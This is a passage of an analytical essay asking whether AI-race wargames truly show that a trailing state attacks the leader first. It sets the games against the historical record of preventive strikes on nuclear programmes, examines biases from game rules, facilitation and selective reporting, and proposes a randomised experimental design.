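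SIGMA counts against the worry that Americans can't play a foreign adversary. But Hanoi's determination to reunify Vietnam was well known in 1964, whereas outsiders know much less about how China's leaders think about AGI. People also retell the SIGMA story because the war happened. A game about a crisis that never happened can't be checked against events, and nobody has listed all the officials' games and scored each for accuracy.

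Players sometimes vouch for a game's realism. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide, remarked that the crisis showed "how realistic Schelling's games are", referring to games that the strategist Thomas Schelling had designed for officials. McNaughton was saying that the crisis felt familiar. His remark is evidence about immersion, the first of the advantages Lin-Greenberg and colleagues list, but little evidence about whether the players had made the choices Kennedy then made.

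### Who has attacked nuclear programmes

States have made preventive attacks on other states' nuclear programmes since 1942, by bombing, raids or sabotage, usually to stop a rival from getting a weapon that would change the balance between them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists the attacks up to 2007, along with others that governments planned and called off. It doesn't sort them by which state was ahead, but the cases are known well enough to sort that way. The table adds the attacks of June 2025, when Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and the United States joined in.

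| Date | Attacker | Target | Ahead in nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | Attacker, though it feared otherwise |
| 1980 | Iran | Osiraq reactor, Iraq | Neither had any |
| 1981 | Israel | Osiraq reactor, Iraq | Attacker |
| 1984 onwards | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Neither had any |
| 1991 | United States | Many sites in Iraq | Attacker |
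| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona, Israel | Target |
| 1993 | United States | Enrichment plant in Iraq | Attacker |
| 1998 | United States and Britain | Machine tool plant in Iraq | Attacker |
| 2007 | Israel | Reactor in Syria | Attacker |
| 2025 | Israel and United States | Enrichment and other sites in Iran | Attacker |

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but few people doubt that it does. If Israel is counted as nuclear-armed, a nuclear-armed state attacked one without nuclear weapons in six of the ten cases. The side that was behind attacked the side that was ahead only once, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the Gulf War and missed by a wide margin.

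Most of the attacks that governments considered but dropped would also have been by the country that was ahead in nuclear weapons. American officials considered striking China's programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994. The Soviet Union thought about attacking China in 1969 and South Africa in the 1970s, and India came close to bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s. Among the countries that were behind, Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, Libya wanted to in 1981, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian sites in 1984.

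So the attacker has usually been the stronger and more advanced side, whereas the facilitators of Intelligence Rising remember runners-up attacking. The pattern fits better with Burdette and Demelash, who expect a state to be more willing to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

However, the record exaggerates the tendency for the state that is ahead to attack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) analysed attacks between 1941 and 2000 on nuclear facilities in states without nuclear weapons. That suits a study of the spread of nuclear weapons, but it leaves out any attack by a laggard on a state that already has them. Fuhrmann's later list includes four cases with a nuclear-armed target. A state that was ahead contemplated two of them and states that were behind contemplated the other two, but only Iraq carried out its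 attack.

Weak states also have fewer chances to attack. Fuhrmann cites Zambia, which might have felt threatened by a South African bomb in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed the programme on its own. If most laggards are like Zambia, the record mainly shows which states are able to attack, as China and the United States both are.

### What made an attack likely

Fuhrmann and Kreps tested several explanations statistically and found that states were more likely to attack a state building a nuclear weapon, or to consider it, when the two had fought before, when the state building the weapon was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann notes that every state without nuclear weapons that was attacked was undemocratic.

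The United States and China fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, their interests differ widely, and China is autocratic. The pattern would therefore make a Chinese AI project a more likely target than an American one, but applying it this way is risky because the democracies in the record were mostly American allies, and few of the countries able to attack them were worried about their bombs.

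Their other result sounds more alarming, because neither the prospect of retaliation nor that of international condemnation deterred states. Yet Fuhrmann describes several cases in which one or the other apparently did. The United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military cost, and India refrained from bombing Pakistan's plant partly because it feared international condemnation. Both findings can hold because Fuhrmann and Kreps counted attacks and serious plans together. Their data treat a government that drew up a plan and then dropped it because of the likely retaliation as one that was willing to strike. Fear of retaliation may do a good deal to stop leaders from ordering an attack, even if it does little to stop them from asking for options.

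The attacks on Iran show that the difficulty and risks of an attack don't always deter leaders at the later stage either. Israel and the United States attacked even though Fuhrmann had written years earlier that Iran would be a much harder target than Iraq or Syria, because it had several important sites instead of one, and that it might retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

### Two near-equal powers

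Patell and Guest's model shows why most of these cases may be a poor guide to a race between the United States and China. In the model, a state holds back as long as the chance that its rival will turn aggressive is no more than *c* / *V*, the harm from war divided by the loss it fears. The Osiraq raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Israel believed its survival was at risk. If the expected harm from the raid was one hundredth of the feared loss, Israel would attack once it thought there was more than a 1% chance that Iraq would turn aggressive. A state that attacks a nuclear power may lose its cities. If that is as bad as losing the race, *c* / *V* is 1, and the state should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will be aggressive.

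In Fuhrmann's cases, no nuclear-armed state struck another's nuclear programme. Some Americans called for such a strike in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered one against China in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal.

Leaders have less reason to avoid a cyberattack than a war, because it does the attacker much less harm, at least if the victim doesn't answer with missiles. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, to the United States and Israel, which were ahead of Iran in nuclear technology. This gives some reason to expect sabotage in an AI race, though by the leader rather than by a country that is behind, and Iran had no comparable way to hit back.

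AI projects are also harder to destroy than reactors. In 1991 some Iraqi nuclear sites survived the American bombing because the Americans didn't know where they were or that they existed. An attacker who destroyed a data centre might not know that a copy of the model was running elsewhere.

The countries in these cases were also at a different stage from the players of most AI games. Israel and the United States already had the bomb, so they weren't racing Iraq to build it but trying to keep others from getting it. The equivalent stage in an AI race comes after one country has built AGI. Runners-up in Intelligence Rising attacked before anyone had built it, and the nuclear record contains very little about that stage.

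The American and Soviet race for the bomb is the closest historical match to an AI race. The Soviet Union was behind and used spies in the Manhattan Project to steal American designs, much as the trailing side steals in *AI 2027*. The United States held a monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to stop the Soviet programme by force. In 1962 the Soviets put shorter-range missiles in Cuba to make up for their shortage of long-range ones, and the United States, which was well ahead, imposed a blockade.

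The Allies repeatedly attacked the heavy water plant in Norway between 1942 and 1944, and sank a ferry carrying what was left of its output. Many of their scientists thought at the time that Germany might be ahead in the race for a bomb, so at least some of those who wanted the raids feared that their side was behind. This is the only case here in which one great power attacked another's work on a decisive weapon while both were still trying to build it. But the two sides were already fighting a world war, so the raids can't show whether the same fear would have been enough to start one.

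## How rules, players and reporting shape who attacks

In the nuclear record, most attacks came from the leader, whereas the facilitators of Intelligence Rising mostly remember attacks by the laggard. A real AI race may differ from the cases in which countries bombed reactors, but the way people design, play and report the games could also explain the contrast. If the rules make attacking a good move for a losing team, players may attack even if they think a real government would not.

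### Nothing left to lose

The rules of Intelligence Rising define how a team wins and how all teams can lose, but they give no credit to a team that finishes second with its country intact. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes the game as implicitly zero-sum.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laggard has a 5% chance of winning if it keeps the peace. Attacking raises this to 20%, but brings a 30% chance of a war that ruins both sides and leaves a 50% chance of a peaceful second place. Players who value a win at 100 and anything else at 0 expect 5 points from keeping the peace and 20 from attacking, so they attack. A government that faces the same odds but values a peaceful second place at 40 expects 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 40 = 43 from keeping the peace and 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 from attacking, so it holds back.

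Designers of military games have long known about this problem. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) describes players who win by starting a global war because nobody wrote down that avoiding one was part of the aim. It found that players with junior jobs in real life are especially likely to do this.

In Intelligence Rising, the leading team can win by continuing its research. An attack uses up an action and tends to make the world less stable, which puts that win at risk. Attacking has the same drawbacks for a trailing team, but that team has less to lose. It would therefore attack more often even if both teams were equally willing to use force.

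Games also tend to end once a player has built AGI, so the leader can't start a war to preserve its monopoly, the kind of war Burdette and Demelash consider more likely.

Some rules affect who has the means to attack. American companies usually start Intelligence Rising with more talent. The American team must pass extra checks to nationalise a company, representing opposition in Congress or the courts, while a Chinese team can do it more easily. In one of the facilitators' examples, China nationalises Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power. These rules may well be realistic, but they tend to give the American side the lead and the Chinese side stronger cyber capabilities.

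### A last turn that everyone can see coming

Players know roughly when a session will end, and an attack in the last turn brings no retaliation. This can encourage earlier attacks too, because if each team expects the other to strike in the last turn anyway, neither gains anything by holding back in the turn before.

Football offers some evidence that a known ending changes behaviour. Since 1998 referees have had to announce how much time they will add at the end of a match. *The Endgame* (Markovich, Banerjee and Seccia, 2019) found that this rule raised the probability of a goal during added time by 28%. In the paper's model, players' effort depends on the time remaining and on who is ahead if they know how long is left, but otherwise their best strategy stays the same as time passes. The 28% covers goals by either team, so it doesn't show that the losing side takes more risks.

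Players can also discover an ending or other cue that the designers meant to hide. The US Navy used to train officers on a computer game called NAVTAG. One officer noticed that the software switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns when missiles were on their way. He kept his radars off until that happened, then turned them on and shot the missiles down.

Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, in an essay printed with *Wargame Pathologies*, contrasts professional wargames with chess, which has no fixed length. Organisers of military games have a set number of days, so they skip stretches of time and assume many of the decisions players would have made in them. Rubel suggests leaving some games unfinished and starting the next game where the last one stopped. In an AI race game run this way, a team that attacked at the end of one session might face the consequences in the next.

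### Rulings and drama

A facilitator has only a few hours with a room of busy people, and Weuve and colleagues warn that bored players may "stir things up" or drop out of their roles. Because a successful sabotage gives everyone something to react to and a failed one may lead nowhere, a facilitator may unintentionally favour bold plans.

Some games create crises by design. A small game by Contrary Research, in which five teams play rivals in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, has an AI game master that creates new crises every round. RAND opens each Day After AGI exercise with an acute crisis for American security or the economy. League and Dawson say that games in general give players a strong, unrealistic bias towards action. This bias doesn't in itself favour either side, but if the laggard already has more reason to attack, it will mostly produce attacks by the laggard.

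Nobody seems to have measured whether the facilitators of AI race games rule in favour of bold moves. *Thumb on the scale*, by Daniel Epstein of Monash University, gives some evidence of how unstable a referee's free rulings can be. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine games of an AI-refereed exercise. For each action, the player had stated the odds of success, and a referee had turned them into a number that a 20-sided die had to reach. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and had the same AI referee rule again. This changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes when the referee could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14 to 16% when it set the number itself.

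If a game depends on ten rulings and each has a 15% chance of coming out differently, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. At 5% per ruling, it is about 40%. One changed ruling can change who attacks first, because a failed theft that is discovered may provoke an attack that a successful, secret theft would not have.

The overall success rate can hide such changes. When a panel of four AI referees replaced the rulebook, 40 of the 378 outcomes changed, but the number of successes changed by only eight. Epstein didn't test human facilitators, who may be either more or less consistent.

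A written rule can also be wrong for years. Rubel recalls a large student wargame in which the American side's air commanders kept complaining about their results. The organisers eventually found that the software made their aircraft only 25% effective at night, because a programmer had written that part before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles arrived.

### Scenarios and the people who play them

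In Intelligence Rising, a team that safely develops radically transformative AI wins outright, so a player who doubts that AGI would bring lasting dominance can't act on that doubt. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, by contrast, argued about whether it would. Intelligence Rising's designers also made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts, so that players would leave thinking advanced AI might arrive sooner than they had expected. The designers were later surprised to find that the faster pace was more accurate.

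A scenario can also make an attack look more useful than it would be. Eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives as one reason to doubt a preventive war. A facilitator removes that reason by ruling that one cyberattack stops the leader's project.

A scenario can give the side that is behind other traits that could also lead it to attack. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, played by language models, one state had better technology but weaker conventional forces. Its rival had stronger conventional forces and leaders who tolerated risk. If the rival struck first, it might have done so because it was behind in technology, or because its instructions described its leaders as willing to gamble.

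Players bring their own assumptions to a game. Many players of Intelligence Rising worked in AI or were training to. People in the field are more likely than most officials to believe that AGI could come soon and decide everything, which makes falling behind more frightening.

Few players were Chinese. Weuve and colleagues warn that people playing an adversary may assume it thinks as they do or, at the other extreme, rigidly follow what their own side believes its doctrine to be, and they advise special preparation for these players. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, even American players had trouble switching quickly from a president of one party to a president of the other. Western players may therefore play China badly, but it is unclear whether this makes China too aggressive in the games. They might exaggerate its hostility, or they might give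 it their own worries about AI safety, which would make it either more careful or quicker to attack a careless American lab.

### Features that push the other way

Several features make attacks by the laggard less likely, or leave only the leader able to attack.

| Feature | Exercise | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero | Intelligence Rising | Discourages attacks by either side |
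| War destroys data centres and safety research, and never improved an ending | Intelligence Rising | Discourages attacks by either side |
| Each turn lasts two years | Intelligence Rising | Gives the laggard few chances to react |
| Organisers ask players to do what their actor really would | AI Futures Project | Discourages desperate gambles |
| Only the American government has players | RAND's Two Moonshots | Leaves only the probable leader able to strike |

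Players may also restrain themselves in front of an audience. Weuve and colleagues say players are sometimes unwilling to go against the norms of their service, agency or country, and behave differently when officials are watching or when they know others will read the report. An American colonel may not want to be remembered for bombing a Chinese laboratory in a game. This might partly explain why Cold War officials played more cautiously than students did.

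In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, at least one team advocated for AI safety, and the facilitators suspect this sometimes reflected the players' own opinions. Players who worry about AI risk can therefore make a game more peaceful in some ways and more desperate in others.

### Which games people hear about

Many results never become public, including those of the Situation Room exercise and most of RAND's runs. Either side may have attacked first in the unpublished games, but an American agency has an obvious reason not to publish one in which the American team did.

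Even without secrecy, people write about some games more readily than others. Suppose that in 100 games, the laggard strikes first in 20, the leader in 20, and nobody strikes in 60. People write up half of the games in which the laggard struck, because a desperate attack makes a good story, and a tenth of the rest. Readers would see accounts of 10 attacks by laggards, two by leaders and six games without an attack. They might conclude that laggards strike first five times as often as leaders, although each struck first in 20 games.

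Sponsors can influence the record too. Rubel describes games in which the sponsor picks the participants and settles most of the analysis beforehand, so that play becomes a discussion of existing results. *Your boss players and sponsor the three witches of wargaming* (2012) lists three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. It says that all three may apply to the people with a stake in any national security wargame. Someone who is sure that China would attack to avoid losing the race can easily write a scenario in which it does, without being dishonest.

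### Six attacks in ten games

Suppose laggards attacked first in six out of ten games. How strongly this supports the claim that a laggard in a real AI race would attack first depends on how often laggards would have attacked first in the games if that claim were false.

Imagine a game whose rules make attacking tempting. Laggards attack in 60% of games if the claim is true, and in 50% even if it is false. The record is then more likely under the true claim by a factor of

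(0.6 / 0.5)^6 × (0.4 / 0.5)^4 ≈ 2.99 × 0.41 ≈ 1.2.

The first part covers the six games with an attack, and the second covers the four without one. Someone who started at even odds should move to about 1.2 to 1, or 55%.

In a better game, laggards attack in 60% of games if the claim is true but in only 20% if it is false. The factor is now

(0.6 / 0.2)^6 × (0.4 / 0.8)^4 = 729 × 0.0625 ≈ 46.

The same six attacks now move even odds to about 46 to 1, a probability of 98%. Each feature that makes laggards attack regardless of what real governments would do raises the 20% and makes the second game more like the first.

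Playing more games helps less than one might expect. Nobody counted the attacks in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, but suppose there were 26, again about 60%. If the games were independent, the odds favoring a 60% attack rate over a 50% one would rise to only about 2.6 to 1.

The games also weren't independent, because they shared a rulebook and three facilitators who exchanged lessons. Suppose there is an even chance that the rulebook makes laggards attack 60% of the time, whatever real governments would do. If it doesn't, the better game's rates of 60% and 20% apply. After ten games with six attacks, the odds reach about 1.96 to 1. After 43 games with 26 attacks they are 2 to 1, and a thousand games at that attack rate wouldn't raise them further. By then it is certain that laggards attack about 60% of the time in this game, but nobody can learn from more sessions whether the rules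 are responsible.

A second game would help more than a thousand repeats of the first. If other designers wrote their own rulebook, with a separate even chance of the same bias, and also found attacks in 60% of many games, the odds would rise to 4 to 1. Five such rulebooks would raise them to 32 to 1. In practice designers read each other's work, and the Contrary Research game borrows its setting from *AI 2027*, so five games by different teams would raise the odds by less. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say they would like other teams, including some in other parts of the world, to develop AI role-plays and compare the lessons.

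### Paths and reasons

Many wargame designers would reply that this arithmetic misses the purpose of a game. Weuve and colleagues say that treating wargames as scientific evidence is not generally useful. They compare good analysis of a game to writing history, which means asking why people decided as they did and what might have happened otherwise. They think a game can raise issues but doesn't teach lessons. The foreword of *Forging Wargamers* similarly complains about senior leaders who treat a game as a pass-or-fail test of their plans, when its value comes from understanding how events unfolded.

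A single game can show a possible path to conflict and a reason for taking it. Suppose a Chinese team hacks an American data centre because it believes Washington would break any promise to leave China alone. A diplomat can then ask whether real Chinese officials have the same fear, and that question is useful even if the hack happened only once.

The reply doesn't cover claims about what usually happens, which people often make about AI race games. When the facilitators of Intelligence Rising write that something happened "frequently", that is a claim about frequency, even if nobody counted.

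Bad rules can distort the reasons players give for attacking as well as how often they attack. A player who attacks because the session ends in ten minutes may say that the country had to act before it was too late. That sounds just like a player whose country is behind and who fears a rival will reach AGI first.

### A test of the question

The closest thing to a proper test is an online experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). People played the same two-player race between companies that Pham and colleagues gave to language models. Both players had the same options, and the game ended at random, so nobody could wait for the last round.

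The researchers preregistered the prediction that people would be more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but people were not. In exploratory analysis, they found that the rival's last move had the strongest influence, as people tended to respond to unsafe development with unsafe development of their own.

Position in the race also mattered. If both players had just made safe choices, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out the player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to make another. The title's claim therefore holds mainly for pairs who had both just made safe choices.

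In Fernández Domingos and Han's study, players got ahead through their own earlier choices rather than by assignment, and those choices may reflect the same traits that made them safe or unsafe later. As in the version for language models, players could not attack.

Others have proposed parts of a better test. The CSIS researchers suggested adding groups whose rival has more AI than they do, and League and Dawson want controlled experiments with AI players. The literature on policy games even has a name, "alternative conditions", for games that vary the players' situation to see how their decisions change. Nobody seems to have run one that compares leaders with laggards in a race between national teams. It could work like this:

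1. Before each game, the organisers draw lots to decide whether the American or the Chinese team starts ahead, and tell both teams the size of the gap. This separates the effect of being behind from the effect of playing China.
2. Both teams get the same hacking strength, armed forces and choice of moves, so that neither seat comes with better weapons.
3. After the fourth turn, a die decides whether there will be another. The organisers have to book far more time than an average game needs. With a 20% chance of stopping after each turn, about one game in nine would continue for ten turns or more beyond the minimum.
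4. People who know each country well play its government. For China these might be scholars of Chinese politics, retired officials and, ideally, people from China. The last group may be hard to recruit, and anyone who fears trouble at home over an imaginary attack on America will play cautiously.
5. Each turn, before learning the results, players write down who they think is ahead and why they chose their moves. Weuve and colleagues quote an estimate that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless somebody records it immediately.
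6. The researchers publish in advance what will count as a first move at each step of the escalation ladder. Two readers who don't know which team started ahead then code the records separately.
7. The researchers report every game, including those in which nothing much happened. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming (2017)*, by a working group of wargamers, makes honest and complete reporting part of its definition of a valid game.

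If laggards struck first in 70% of the games in which anyone struck, researchers would need about 50 such games for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from an even split. If half of all games passed without a strike, they would have to run about 100. The 115 teams in Schneider and colleagues' experiment on hacking and nuclear weapons would have been enough for 57 two-sided games, so running 100 is ambitious but not unrealistic.

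Even if organisers assigned roles at random, the rules could still make attacking tempting only for the team that is behind. Researchers could partly address this by varying the scoring. In a random half of the games, a team would either win or lose. In the other half, a team would also get credit for finishing second at peace. If trailing teams attacked more than leaders only in the win-or-lose games, the scoring would probably be the cause. If they did so in both halves, the scoring could not be the whole explanation.
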